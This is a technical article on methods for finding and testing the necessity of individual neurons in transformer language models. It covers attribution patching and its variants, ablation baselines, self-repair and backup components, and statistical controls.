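Pruning makes a model smaller by permanently setting some of its weights to zero. In *Mechanistic Failure Modes of Weight Pruning in Transformer Language Models*, Faumi and Sumanathilaka (2026) pruned GPT-2 small in twelve ways and tested the circuit that completes the sentence about Mary and John. They removed 30%, 50% or 70% of either the neurons or the attention heads, choosing them at random or by the size of their weights.

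Removing 30% of the neurons, chosen by weight size, left all 26 heads of the circuit in place, but accuracy fell from 94.8% to 17.7%. Guessing between the two names would give about 50%, so the model was systematically choosing the wrong one. One Name Mover head gave 60% of its attention to the repeated name and 12% to the correct one. Removing the same number of randomly chosen neurons lowered accuracy less, to 35.6%, but did more harm to the prediction of ordinary stories.

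Path patching showed that the connection from the S-Inhibition heads to the Name Mover heads had weakened in all twelve pruned models. Removing 30% of the neurons at random reduced the connection's effect by 35%. Removing the same share by weight size reduced it by 117%, slightly reversing it. The heads at both ends were intact, so the cause must have been a change in what they read from the residual stream. Checking only whether the important heads were still present would not have revealed the weakened connection.

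The experiment shows that attention heads can depend on a group of about 11,000 neurons, but not that those neurons were weakly active. Faumi and Sumanathilaka ranked neurons by the length of their input weights, not by their activations. A neuron with short input weights tends to have a pre-activation that varies little, so removing such neurons would come close to a test of weak activity. But the paper is inconsistent about which neurons they removed. According to its description of the method, they removed the neurons with the shortest input weights first, but its explanation of the results refers to the loss of the largest neurons.

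## Gradient-based attribution

Gradient-based attribution estimates the effect of patching each neuron, for all neurons at once. The estimate depends on both how much patching would change the neuron's activation and how sensitive the output is to that change, so a weakly active neuron can still score highly.

### Attribution patching

Let m(a) be the output measure as a function of one neuron's activation a, with everything else about the input fixed. Patching replaces a with another value b and measures m(b) − m(a). A first-order Taylor expansion approximates m by a straight line that has the same slope at a:

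m(b) ≈ m(a) + (b − a) × m′(a)

Subtracting m(a) from both sides gives the attribution patching estimate:

m(b) − m(a) ≈ (b − a) × m′(a)

The slope m′(a) is the gradient. A backward pass computes it for every neuron by working from the output back through the layers. Kramár and colleagues point out that if b comes from a corrupted prompt, the whole calculation takes two forward passes and one backward pass, however many neurons there are.

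With b = 0, the estimate is −a × m′(a). Gradient times activation is the same number without the minus sign, so it is attribution patching with a zero baseline. It therefore shares the blind spot of ablation to zero, as the three neurons from the earlier worked example show:

| Neuron | Activation | Gradient | Gradient × activation | Attribution patching to the resting level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
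| A | 4 | 0.05 | 0.2 | −0.2 |
| B | 0.1 | 30 | 3 | −3 |
| C | 0 | −3 | 0 | −6 |

Gradient times activation ranks B first, although A's activation is 40 times as large. It gives C a score of zero because C's activation is zero. If the baseline is instead C's resting level of 2, C's estimate is (2 − 0) × (−3) = −6, and C ranks first. The estimates match the true effects only because the example is linear.

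After the gradients are computed, trying another baseline takes one subtraction and one multiplication per neuron. A researcher can therefore score each neuron against zero, its resting level and its values on several corrupted prompts, and keep the largest score.

The score also doesn't depend on the arbitrary scale of a gated neuron's activation. Dividing the activation by c and multiplying the output vector by c multiplies the gradient by c, so the product of activation and gradient stays the same.

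The score uses the gradient with respect to the activation, not the pre-activation. This matters when C is a ReLU neuron that is off. A slight change in its pre-activation then has no effect, so the gradient with respect to the pre-activation is zero and C would score zero with any baseline. Kramár and colleagues use the activation for the related reason that the output measure is closer to a linear function of the activation than of the pre-activation.

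### Integrated gradients

Integrated gradients replaces the slope at a single point with the average slope between the baseline and the actual activation:

score = (a − b) × ∫₀¹ m′(b + α(a − b)) dα

Sundararajan, Taly and Yan devised the method in 2017 for a network's inputs. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes several later versions for neurons.

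If only one neuron moves, the score is exactly m(a) − m(b), by the fundamental theorem of calculus. In practice, one averages the gradient at a few points. In the earlier example of a ReLU neuron that switches on when another neuron's activation passes 0.05, the gradient at 0.1 predicts twice the true effect of moving that activation to 0. Of ten evenly spaced points from 0.01 to 0.1, the first five have a gradient of 0 and the other five have a gradient of 60. The average gradient, 30, multiplied by the 0.1 change in activation gives the true effect, 3.

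For a single neuron, however, this method takes ten forward and ten backward passes to approximate what one patched run measures exactly. It saves computation only if it changes many neurons' activations at once, and then each neuron's score also depends on the changes to the others.

The table gives the cost for N neurons and one pair of prompts, with S steps for integrated gradients.

| Method | Forward passes | Backward passes |
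|---|---|---|
| Exact patching | N + 2 | 0 |
| Gradient × activation | 1 | 1 |
| Attribution patching | 2 | 1 |
| Integrated gradients, all neurons moving together | about S | S |
| Integrated gradients, one neuron at a time | about N × S | N × S |

In *When Attribution Patching Lies*, Zhang and Wang (2026) estimate that moving attention heads one at a time in ten steps would take about 25 days per task on one graphics processor, in models with 8 billion parameters or more. Doing the same for neurons would take longer because there are far more of them.

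### When a straight line is accurate enough

Zhang and Wang write the error of attribution patching as the next term of the Taylor expansion plus a remainder:

error = ½ (b − a)² m″(a) + remainder

Here m″ is the rate at which the slope changes. If the output measure is smooth, the remainder shrinks at least as fast as the cube of the distance. Halving the distance halves the estimate but divides the main part of the error by four, so the relative error also halves. The estimate will therefore usually be more accurate for setting a neuron at 0.1 to zero than for setting one at 4 to zero. Neuron C doesn't have this advantage, because its resting level is 2 units away.

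The faster the slope changes, the shorter the move has to be. Near a threshold, as in the ReLU example, even a move of 0.1 can be too long.

Exact patching of the highest-scoring neurons will expose an overestimate like the one in that example. An underestimate is harder to catch. If the activation starts at 0, on the flat side of the threshold, the neuron's score is zero, so it won't be selected for patching.

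Zhang and Wang propose a reliability score, which divides the size of the main error term by the size of the estimate:

|b − a| × |m″(a)| / (2 |m′(a)|)

They tested it on attention heads and MLP neurons in Pythia-410M. Flagging every component with a score above 0.3 caught 89% of those whose estimates were off by more than half, but only 36% of the flagged components had errors that large. The score can't detect the ReLU threshold, because the slope is constant on either side of it, which makes m″ zero. GELU and SiLU bend gradually, so the score is more likely to detect a threshold in models that use them.

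Most of the error comes from later layers, not from the component's own activation function. In three model families, Zhang and Wang found that the output measure curved 2 to 66 times as much as the activation function, and the two curvatures were almost uncorrelated (0.04). The shape of GELU near zero is therefore a poor guide to whether the estimate for a weakly active neuron is reliable.

The linear estimate seems to work well for MLP neurons. When Zhang and Wang added the m″ term, the error fell by 56% to 67% for patched pre-activations but by only 2% to 7% for patched activations. They take the small gain as a sign that the output is already nearly linear in the activation. The gain would also be small if most of the error came from sharp thresholds, which this term can't correct.

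Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026), in *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, compared attribution estimates directly with exact patching in three MLP layers of Gemma-2-9B, each with 14,336 neurons. They replaced the largest estimates with exact effects until the errors, summed over all neurons, were 1% of the summed effects. This took 32 exact measurements per layer for subject–verb agreement, 2,416 for sentences like the one about Mary and John, and 5,664 for recalling facts.

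With 256 exact measurements per layer, they found nearly all of the ten neurons with the largest effects. The gradient therefore seems to miss few large effects on these tasks, but the result doesn't separate weakly active neurons from strongly active ones.

Zhang and colleagues also found that the errors in the estimates for one prompt tend to have the same sign. They measured a small sample of neurons exactly and added the sample's median error to every unchecked estimate. The average error was 17% to 26% lower than when they used the same time to check more of the largest estimates. Because every unchecked estimate gets the same correction, this method can't single out a neuron that the gradient missed.

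### Saturated attention

The gradient can greatly underestimate a large effect that passes through attention. Suppose a head scores one token 8 points above another, so the first gets 99.97% of the weight. If patching a component removes this difference, the weight falls to 50%. Softmax is almost flat at the starting point, so the gradient predicts a fall of only 0.27 percentage points.

Kramár and colleagues address this with AtP*, an improved version of attribution patching. An attention head computes its scores by comparing vectors called queries and keys. When the patched component is a query or a key, AtP* recomputes the softmax exactly and uses the gradient only for the steps after it. Doing this for all queries and keys adds less computation than two forward passes.

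This fix doesn't help with MLP neurons. If a neuron's write changes a later head's query, the estimate of the neuron's effect still depends on the slope of the softmax. But weakly active neurons should seldom have this problem, because it arises when a write shifts the attention scores by several points, which a short write is unlikely to do.

### Effects that cancel

A small error in estimating one part of a neuron's effect can hide most of its total effect when the parts nearly cancel. Suppose a neuron raises a logit by 12 directly and lowers it by 10 through a later layer, for a total effect of 2. If the gradient overstates the indirect part by 18%, the estimated total is 12 − 11.8 = 0.2, a tenth of the true effect.

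To deal with this, AtP* repeats the backward pass once for each layer, each time blocking the gradient through that layer's contribution to the residual stream. It then adds up the absolute values of the estimates and divides by the number of layers minus one. In a four-layer model with the neuron in layer one and the indirect effect in layer three, the calculation is:

| Blocked layer | Estimate |
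|---|---|
| One | 0 |
| Two | 0.2 |
| Three | 12 |
| Four | 0.2 |
| Combined score | 12.4 / 3 ≈ 4.1 |

The combined score is about twice the true effect, but it is high enough to put the neuron on a shortlist, and exact patching can then measure the effect accurately.

Kramár and colleagues tested Pythia-12B with a pair of prompts about which country Barcelona or Beijing is in. Blocking layers greatly improved the rank of the neurons that plain attribution patching had most underrated. But cancellation often depends on the prompt, so averaging over many prompts reduces the problem without extra backward passes. For neurons, Kramár and colleagues recommend AtP* for a single pair of prompts and plain attribution patching for a large set.

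### Relevance patching

A gradient depends on the exact slope of every later nonlinear function, which can make the estimates noisy over many layers. Relevance patching replaces some of these slopes with steadier ones. Jafari, Eberle and colleagues introduced it in *RelP* (2025). Arora and colleagues developed it at about the same time and applied it to individual MLP neurons.

The forward pass doesn't change. The backward pass follows four rules:

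- Treat the number that normalisation divides the stream by as a constant.
- Treat the attention weights as constants.
- Write SiLU(t) as t × σ(t), where σ is the sigmoid, and treat σ(t) as a constant.
- Halve the gradient where a gated neuron multiplies its two numbers.

The last rule prevents double counting. If a neuron multiplies 3 by 2 to get 6, multiplying each number by its gradient gives 3 × 2 and 2 × 3, which add up to 12. Halving both restores the total to 6.

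Arora and colleagues tested the method on subject–verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B, with prompts such as "The secretaries near the cars". They scored neurons on 300 pairs of prompts, kept the highest-scoring ones and set the others to their mean activations. On 40 new pairs, the model with about 200 neurons kept preferred the correct verb form almost as strongly as the full model did. Setting those neurons to their means and keeping the rest removed nearly all the preference. Integrated gradients needed more neurons to do as well, despite using ten backward passes instead of one.

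The advantage over plain attribution patching is less clear. *RelP* reports closer agreement with exact patching, mainly for the residual stream and the outputs of whole MLP layers. Arora and colleagues found the same average error, 0.08, for both methods on a benchmark of five tasks in Llama 3.1 that scores connections between attention heads and whole MLP layers.

The rules can also hide how a small write has a large effect. They treat attention weights as constants, so a neuron gets no credit for shifting a head's attention between two tokens with nearly equal scores. An entropy neuron gets no credit for its main effect, changing the number that the final normalisation divides by.

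The rule for SiLU works best for large changes. If a later neuron's gate pre-activation goes from −3 to 0, SiLU's output rises by 0.142. The rule gives exactly this result, but the ordinary gradient predicts a fall of 0.26. If a weak write moves the pre-activation only from −3 to −2.9, the output falls by 0.009, as the ordinary gradient predicts, whereas the rule predicts a rise of 0.005. Plain attribution patching may therefore be the better choice for weakly active neurons, although nobody seems to have compared the two on such neurons.

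Arora and colleagues also found a single neuron with a large effect. They asked Llama 3.1 8B Instruct 50 questions like "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" In most cases, rescaling the activation of one neuron in layer 23 could switch the top answer from the capital to the state. They don't report how strongly the neuron normally activates.

### Scores that change when other neurons are off

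A neuron's score is computed with every other neuron working normally, so it can change when another neuron is switched off. Suppose two neurons each have an activation of 0.8, and a logit rises one-for-one with their sum until the sum reaches 1. The sum is 1.6, so a slight change in either neuron has no effect on the logit, and both score zero. If one neuron is switched off, the sum falls to 0.8 and the other neuron's score rises from 0 to 0.8. Switching off both because they scored zero would lower the logit by 1.

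Song and colleagues ran into this problem when they used attribution scores for sparse activation. In Phi-2, switching off neurons in earlier layers changed the scores in later ones, and MLP neurons' scores changed more than those of attention heads. Recalculating the scores after each layer would fix this but takes many passes, so they add a correction instead:

corrected score = a × m′(a) + ½ |a| × G

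G is the length of the vector of gradients for all neurons in the layer. Song and colleagues prove that switching off the neuron causes an error of between zero and |a| × G in a later layer's scores. They use one half because the errors they measured in Phi-2 averaged about 0.47 of the upper limit.

The table adds results for the gradient-based scores to the earlier ones for magnitude. Only Phi-2's MLP neurons are switched off. The figures are BLEU scores on TruthfulQA, where the unaltered model gets 33.9.

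| Share switched off | Magnitude | Integrated gradients | Gradient × activation | Corrected score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 24.3 | 26.2 | 24.3 | 37.5 |
| 40% | 23.2 | 23.0 | 21.9 | 35.8 |
| 60% | 24.2 | 18.0 | 17.3 | 31.5 |
| 80% | 13.1 | 15.8 | 17.6 | 27.3 |
| 90% | 12.2 | 14.2 | 16.2 | 22.7 |

The corrected score preserves the answers much better than magnitude at every sparsity level. Plain gradient times activation beats magnitude only when 80% or more of the neurons are off. In Llama-3-8B, with attention heads switched off as well, the plain score does much worse than magnitude over most of the range, scoring 4.2 against 13.6 with half of the neurons and heads off. Song and colleagues conclude that gradient-based scores work better than magnitude, but their results support this consistently only for the corrected score.

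The correction favours strongly active neurons, so this success isn't evidence that weakly active ones matter. If neurons A, B and C made up a whole layer, G would be about 30.1. The corrected scores would be 60.5 for A, 4.5 for B and 0 for C, which is the same order as ranking by activation.

In a real layer, the correction has even more influence. The squares of the gradients add up to G², so at most 100 neurons in a layer can have a gradient larger than a tenth of G. For the other 10,140 or more neurons in a Phi-2 layer, the correction is at least five times as large as the original score. The corrected score should therefore rank nearly all neurons much as magnitude does, so it is hard to explain why the corrected score preserves the answers so much better than magnitude.

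Part of the answer may be that gradient times activation and the corrected score keep their signs. A neuron that lowers the probability of the model's chosen next token can get a negative score, and the neurons with the lowest scores are switched off first. Switching off 20% of the neurons this way raised BLEU above the unaltered model's score. The experiment therefore favours neurons that raise the chosen token's probability, and a neuron that strongly lowers it could be among the first switched off even if it is necessary by the working definition.

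### Recovering known neurons

Another way to check an attribution score is to see whether it finds neurons already identified by other means. Feucht and colleagues found 28 neurons in layer 18 of Llama-3.1-8B that add numbers and that the model reuses for questions about hours, months and weekdays. They learned which directions in the model's internal state carry the calculation, then picked the neurons whose output vectors point along those directions.

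Shilov and colleagues scored the layer's 14,336 neurons by the size of gradient times activation, averaged over 256 prompts of each kind, and looked at the top 40.

| Type of question | Known neurons | Found in the top 40 |
|---|---|---|
| Addition | 28 | 17 |
| Hours | 26 | 20 |
| Months | 16 | 13 |
| Weekdays | 15 | 14 |

A random choice of 40 neurons would contain fewer than 0.1 of the 28 addition neurons on average, so the score does find relevant neurons. However, Shilov and colleagues don't report how active the recovered neurons were or how many of them a ranking by magnitude would have found. If the addition neurons are strongly active on arithmetic, ranking by magnitude might have found many of them too.

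We also can't tell why the score left out 11 of the addition neurons. Some may have had activations near zero, where the score is low whatever the gradient. Others may have had small effects, since Feucht and colleagues chose neurons by the direction of their output vectors rather than by ablating them one at a time.

One could look for weakly active neurons directly by shortlisting those that rank high by attribution but low by norm-weighted magnitude, then patching each one. Using several baselines would add neurons like C to the shortlist. At 1,000 runs per second, patching 1,000 neurons for one pair of prompts takes one second.

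Such a search could still miss neurons on the flat side of a threshold. Kramár and colleagues describe a check that patches random groups of neurons, so the choice of neurons doesn't depend on activations or gradients. For each neuron outside the shortlist, the check compares the average effect of patching groups that include the neuron with the average effect of patching groups that don't. A large difference points to a neuron that the shortlist missed. If no neuron shows a large difference, the results give an upper limit, at a chosen level of confidence, on the effect of any single missed neuron. The check assumes that the effects of patching several neurons roughly add up, so it can fail when neurons substitute for one another.

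## Why it is hard to confirm that a neuron is necessary

Suppose a search finds a neuron with an activation of 0.1 and a high attribution score. We can test whether the model depends on this neuron by ablating it, but the result is easy to misread. The output may change a lot because of the value that replaced the activation, or change little because other neurons compensated for the loss.

### What a claim of necessity has to specify

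Let T be a neuron or a group of neurons. Write m(x; R) for the output measure on input x when the rest of the model is in state R, and m(x; R, T = b) for its value when one also sets T to the baseline b. T is necessary if

average over x of |m(x; R) − m(x; R, T = b)| > τ

Whether a neuron counts as necessary therefore depends on the choice of inputs, output measure, threshold τ, baseline b and state R of the other neurons.

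R is the easiest to overlook, because it is usually the intact model. Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026) show how much it can matter in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*. They ablated attention heads in GPT-2 small on sentences like the one about Mary and John, using values from prompts with other names. Ablating the 118 heads outside the known circuit lowered the logit difference by 1.44 when the circuit's 26 heads were intact, but raised it by 1.08 when those 26 were off.

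In the same experiment, ablating the 26 heads lowered the logit difference by 4.75, while ablating all 144 lowered it by only 3.68. A larger group can thus be less necessary than a smaller group inside it. The same can happen with two neurons whose contributions cancel, since ablating either one changes the output but ablating both doesn't. A group can also be necessary even though none of its members is necessary on its own.

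Testing whether component B's effect depends on component A requires changing both. In *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?*, Kadu, Kalyanasundaram and Krishnan (2026) calculate how much patching one component at a time leaves undetermined. Suppose the output is a polynomial of degree three or less in the components' values, and the components affect each other linearly. With two components, the polynomial has 10 coefficients, and single patches determine only 7 independent combinations of them. With five components, it has 56 coefficients, and single patches determine only 16 independent combinations.

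However, the interactions that a test could miss may be small. Kadu and colleagues changed an S-Inhibition head in GPT-2 small, then measured a Name Mover head's effect with two extra runs, one that held the Name Mover's output at its original value and one that replaced it. In the median run, the Name Mover's effect had changed by only 2.6% of its typical size. They call this result exploratory.

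### Deleting information and inserting false information

Replacing an activation can do two kinds of damage, which *Optimal ablation for interpretability* calls deletion and spoofing. Deletion removes the information the activation carried about the input. Spoofing inserts false information, so that later layers process the input as if it were a different text, or receive a combination of signals that never occurred in training.

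The common baselines differ in how far they move a neuron. If its activation has mean μ and standard deviation σ over some text, the average squared distance moved is:

| Baseline | Replacement value | Average squared distance |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | σ² + μ² |
| Mean | μ | σ² |
| Resampled | The neuron's value on another random input | 2σ² |
| Peak | Its most common value, p | σ² + (μ − p)² |
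| Optimal | The constant c that raises the loss least | σ² + (μ − c)² |

Mean ablation changes the neuron's activation least by this measure, and resampling doubles the squared distance because the replacement varies too. Pochinkov and colleagues found that resampling usually does the most damage. When they ablated a random half of the attention neurons in Mistral 7B, next-token accuracy fell from 60% to 51% with peak ablation, 50% with mean ablation and 48% with zero ablation. It fell to between 18% and 27% when the replacement values came from random characters, random tokens or generated text. No baseline was consistently best, and MLP neurons may behave differently.

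*Optimal ablation for interpretability* argues that any damage beyond what the optimal constant causes must be spoofing, because the constant carries no information about the input. On the sentences about two names, replacing the output of the median attention head or MLP layer in GPT-2 small with its optimal constant caused 11% as much damage as replacing it with zero, 18% as much as resampling it and 33% as much as replacing it with its mean. By this argument, most of the damage from the usual baselines there is spoofing. A single neuron's optimal constant is just one number, so one can find it by trying a range of values.

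Two made-up neurons show how the baseline can mislead in both directions. The first, a quiet neuron, has an activation of 0 on the tested prompts. Over ordinary text, its activation is 2 on 80% of tokens and 0 on the rest, and each unit of activation lowers the logit of the right answer by 3. The second, a constant neuron, has an activation of 3 on all text, and the logit falls by 2 for each unit its activation moves away from 3.

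| Baseline | Effect of ablating the quiet neuron | Effect of ablating the constant neuron |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | −6 |
| Mean | −4.8 | 0 |
| Resampled | −4.8 on average | 0 |
| Peak | −6 | 0 |
| Optimal for the tested prompts | 0 | 0 |

Zero ablation misses the quiet neuron because its activation is already zero. It also makes the constant neuron look necessary, although that neuron carries no information about the input and a fixed bias could replace it.

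Optimal ablation handles the constant neuron correctly, but choosing the constant using only the tested prompts makes it miss the quiet neuron, because the best constant for those prompts is 0. Choosing the constant using text on which the quiet neuron is sometimes at 0 and sometimes at 2 avoids this if the output depends on the difference, because no single constant will then suit both cases.

Moving the quiet neuron to 2 may itself be spoofing. Similarly, giving the English neurons described earlier their average gate values from other languages may have caused some of the damage by falsely signaling that the text wasn't English. Replacing their gate values with a constant chosen over all seven languages would better measure how much the model relies on them.

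### Ablation as an uncontrolled dose

For a weakly active neuron, zero can be a surprisingly extreme value. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, place each replacement value v on a scale set by two matched prompts. If the neuron's activation is a on the tested prompt and a′ on its partner, the dose is

λ = 2(midpoint − v) / (a′ − a)

where the midpoint is halfway between a and a′. A dose of 1 leaves the activation unchanged, 0 removes the difference between the prompts, and −1 swaps in the partner's value.

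If a is 0.3 and a′ is 0.1, setting the neuron to zero gives a dose of −2, which more than reverses the difference. If a is 0.1 and a′ is 0.3, it gives a dose of 2, which exaggerates the difference instead of removing it. So zeroing a neuron that supports the right answer on both prompts would hurt one answer and help the other. Mean ablation has a similar problem when the two activations are close together, because even a small distance between the mean and their midpoint then becomes a large dose.

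### Redundancy in two neuron communities

The six-neuron "an" community is a clear case of a necessary group. Shilov and colleagues found that ablating it produced a median KL divergence of 4.99, whereas ablating six random neurons had almost no effect. Ablating all the neurons in the same six layers, except four that are always on, produced a median of only 3.15.

To test whether any one member was necessary, Shilov and colleagues took 100 prompts that the community explains and ablated all the other MLP neurons in the six layers, again leaving the four intact. Then they tried all 64 ways of keeping or ablating the six members.

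| Members kept | Mean KL divergence |
|---|---|
| All six | 0.06 |
| Any five | 0.06–0.07 |
| All except L14:11888 and L5:3846 | 0.65 |
| All except those two and L12:14182 | 2.20 |
| Only L5:3846 and L12:14182 | about 0.2 |
| Only L14:11888 and L5:3846 | 0.07 |
| Only L14:11888 | 0.68 |
| None | 4.56 |

(L14:11888 is neuron 11888 in layer 14.)

Keeping L14:11888 restores most of the behaviour when the other five neurons are off, but removing it makes almost no difference when they are on. Shilov and colleagues call this redundant voting, meaning that the neurons contribute unequally and can partly replace one another. Even the pair whose removal does the most damage falls just short of their 0.7 threshold for necessity, though it would pass a threshold of 0.5. Testing the neurons one at a time would have missed the whole group.

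By contrast, in the community that copies a name from earlier in the text, which has seven neurons in four layers, removing L23:6134 alone raises the mean KL divergence from 0.05 to 7.37. But this test also turned off the MLP neurons outside the community in those layers, including any that could have substituted for L23:6134. The result shows that the rest of the community can't replace L23:6134, but other neurons might do so in the intact model. Shilov and colleagues don't report how active any of these neurons were.

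### Self-repair

A substitute may already be contributing before the ablation, as the voters in the "an" community do. In self-repair, later components change their output after the ablation and make up for some of the loss.

In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) compared each layer's direct effect on the logit of the most likely token with the total effect of ablating the layer. They used 1,209 prompts about facts and Chinchilla 7B, a language model with 32 layers. For most prompts and layers, the total effect was smaller than the direct effect, even though it should be at least as large, since ablating a layer can also disrupt later ones.

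When an attention layer was removed, two changes in later layers partly made up for the loss. A later attention layer often raised the most likely token's logit more than before, and late MLP layers, which normally lower that logit, lowered it less. When the removed layer was in the middle of the model, the two changes together restored about 70% of the loss. If a neuron added 1 to a logit and the model restored 70% of it, ablating the neuron would lower the logit by only 0.3.

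Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, ablated individual attention heads on ordinary text, in models with up to 7 billion parameters. They define

self-repair = change in the logit − change in the head's direct effect

Many later heads showed self-repair, but it was partial and varied widely from token to token. Sometimes it more than made up for the ablation, so removing a useful head improved the prediction.

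Part of the repair comes from normalisation. Removing a head's output usually shortens the stream vector, so the final normalisation divides everything else by a smaller number. If S is the divisor before the ablation and S′ the divisor after it, then

change in the logit = (S/S′ − 1) × original logit + (S/S′) × change in direct effect

Suppose the logit is 15, S/S′ is 1.02 and the head's direct effect falls by 0.5. The logit then changes by 0.30 − 0.51 = −0.21. This drop is less than half of the direct loss, even though no later neuron or head has responded. Rushing and Nanda give a rough estimate that normalisation makes up for around 30% of a head's direct effect. In one head they examined closely, zero ablation reduced the residual stream's norm on every token tested, mean ablation on 99% and resampling on 91%.

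Individual MLP neurons can also compensate for a removed attention head. Some neurons normally cancel part of an earlier head's output, and they cancel less of it when the head is removed. In Llama-7B, on over 40% of the tokens where one head's direct effect was largest, a single neuron restored at least 10% of that effect, though different neurons did this on different texts. In Pythia-160M, no neuron was among the ten that restored the most on more than 16% of tokens.

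### Standing opposition or a dormant backup

Ahmad and colleagues argue that much self-repair isn't a reaction at all. They asked four models whether statements were true or false. In each model, one or two neurons carried more than half of the effect. In Llama-3-8B, swapping one neuron's activation for its value on the opposite statement cut the total preference for the right answers from 7.78 to 3.67 logits. (This neuron separates true from false statements sharply, so it is not an obvious case of weak activity.)

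They then changed the dose λ on these neurons in steps and measured how much later neurons, and some other directions, supported the right answer. The contribution E of each was close to a straight line:

E(λ) = own + γλ

For example, with own = 0.5 and γ = −1.5, a later neuron contributes −1 in the unaltered model, so it opposes the right answer. At a dose of 0, it contributes 0.5. This increase of 1.5 looks like a response to the damage, but the same fixed slope, γ, produces both values.

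Of 81 directions tested, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of those slopes were negative. Lines fitted to three doses predicted two doses in between fairly well, whereas the response of a component that switched on only after a failure would stay flat and then jump. Normalisation explained at most 4.5% of the changes that Ahmad and colleagues checked. The counts may not be typical, because they chose directions that promote or suppress words related to truth and tested only one task at one token.

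The strongest evidence that some components become important only after others are removed comes from attention heads. Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, removed the three main Name Mover heads from GPT-2 small. The margin between the two names fell only from 2.57 to 2.29, while the direct contribution of eight known backup heads rose from 0.57 to 1.68. Holding those eight at their original outputs lowered the margin by a further 0.57, so their response offset part of the damage.

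Not every head known as a backup works this way. Vaidyanathan and colleagues found that three of the four that most resemble Name Movers had almost the same effect whether or not the Name Movers were ablated. Another head's effect grew from 0.05 to 0.31 when they were ablated. The two papers used different ablations, which may explain some of the difference.

None of these experiments selected weakly active neurons. However, McGrath and colleagues and Ahmad and colleagues both found that compensation is roughly proportional to the disturbance. If this holds for small disturbances, the model would make up for the same share of a small loss as of a large one, so self-repair would still hide part of the effect of removing a weakly active neuron.

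### Whether a compensated neuron is necessary

Rushing and Nanda ask whether a component with a large direct effect and perfect self-repair is irrelevant, or important but compensated for. McGrath and colleagues suggest that theories of actual causality, which deal with similar puzzles outside machine learning, may help. In a standard example, two children throw stones at a bottle, and the first stone breaks it. The first throw caused the bottle to break, but it wasn't necessary, because the second stone would have broken it a moment later.

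By the same reasoning, a fully compensated neuron isn't necessary in the intact model, even if the model uses it. It may become necessary if we hold the compensating components at their original outputs, which is a different choice of R. The first result matters for removing a behaviour by ablating the neuron, and the second matters for explaining how the model reached its answer. It seems best to report both, and not to call the neuron necessary based on the second alone.

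Self-repair is usually partial, so Rushing and Nanda expect the most important components to stand out anyway. They worry more about borderline cases, and a weakly active neuron with a modest effect could easily be one.

### Searching for groups

A group of n neurons has 2ⁿ subsets. Shilov and colleagues could test all 64 subsets of six neurons, but a group of 20 has over a million. Llama-3.1-8B has about 1.6 × 10¹⁶ possible groups of three neurons. Testing them all on one prompt would take about half a million years at 1,000 runs per second.

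A shortlist based on the intact model can leave out a backup neuron. Suppose a logit is 3 × max(a, b), where a and b are two neurons' activations, with a = 1 and b = 0.9. A third neuron also has an activation of 0.9 but affects nothing.

| Neuron ablated to zero | Fall in the logit, first neuron on | Further fall, first neuron off |
|---|---|---|
| First | 0.3 | |
| Second | 0 | 2.7 |
| Third | 0 | 0 |

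While the first neuron is on, the second and third have the same activation, and both have zero gradient and zero ablation effect. Gong and colleagues prove that no score based on these three quantities can always tell a dormant backup from an irrelevant component.

Their solution is to remove the suspected component, ablate each of the others in turn, and rank them by how much their effects grew after the removal. On GPT-2 small, this ranked a known backup head above another head 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best score from the intact model. The running time grows in proportion to the number of candidates. Testing every neuron in Llama-3.1-8B, with two runs each, would take about 15 minutes per prompt at the same speed.

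The method has been less accurate beyond that circuit. Across twelve tests on several mechanisms in attention heads, its ranking agreed with a direct measurement of repair in eleven, but the average correlation was only 0.12. The method can also fail if two backups can replace each other, because ablating either one then has little effect even after the first neuron has been ablated.

Another check is to remove a group of neurons and repeat the whole search to see whether a replacement turns up. *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026) did this with circuits that process whether something is alive, and found almost no replacement in any of four models. The paper notes that there could still be a backup that would only be found with a different measure, different text or a much larger group.

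Researchers can also turn down other components at random while testing each one. This reveals some redundancy, because the components that could substitute for the tested one are sometimes weakened at the same time. In *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models*, Christensen and Smith (2025) define a component's importance as, roughly, the lowest level it can be turned down to without changing the output while others are turned down too. They caution that interactions within the model still affect what such ablations measure.

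### Chance findings and matched controls

Ablating a neuron to a fixed value gives an exact result for the prompt tested, but generalising from a sample of prompts introduces sampling error. This becomes a serious problem when researchers test many neurons. If none of Llama-3.1-8B's 458,752 neurons had any average effect, a test with a 5% false-positive rate would still flag about 23,000 of them. With independent, normally distributed errors, the largest estimate would typically be about 4.7 standard errors above zero, and the cutoff would have to be about 5.3 standard errors to keep the chance of even one false positive below 5%. Trying several baselines and output measures further increases the risk of false positives.

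The simplest remedy is to test a few candidates on prompts that weren't used to find them. A neuron that ranked first by chance will usually rank lower on new prompts.

New prompts can't show whether the result is specific to the neuron, though. For that, one needs controls that disturb the model equally. Many of the random controls in this literature match only the number of neurons. For one neuron, a better control is another neuron in the same layer, moved so that

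|b′ − a′| · ‖w′‖ = |b − a| · ‖w‖

where the primes mark the control. If the suspected neuron moves by 0.1 and its output vector has length 60, it changes the stream by a vector of length 6. A control neuron whose output vector has length 2 should therefore move by 3. Using other neurons' output vectors is a stricter test than adding random vectors, to which models tend to be less sensitive.

Gong and colleagues used an even stricter control for groups. From 5,000 random sets of three heads, they chose the 16 that best matched the Name Movers in depth, damage to the task and overall change in the output. When they removed these sets instead of the Name Movers, the effects of known backups grew more than those of other heads only 40% of the time, slightly worse than chance. The growth in the backups' effects therefore depended on which heads were missing, not just on the amount of damage.

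### Testing a suspected neuron

The following procedure combines these checks for a neuron that seems both weakly active and necessary.

1. Choose the prompts, output measure, threshold and baselines in advance, and use prompts that played no part in finding the neuron. This rules out a definition chosen to fit the result, and makes a lucky finding unlikely to survive.

2. Multiply the activation's distance from zero, and from its resting level, by the length of the output vector, and rank the neuron within its layer on both. This rules out a neuron that looks weak only because its output vector is long.

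3. Ablate the neuron alone to zero, to its resting level, to its values on several matched prompts and to the optimal constant for a broad range of text. An effect at all of them rules out an artefact of one baseline. If only zero has an effect, the neuron may just supply a constant. If every baseline except zero has one, the model may depend on the neuron staying quiet.

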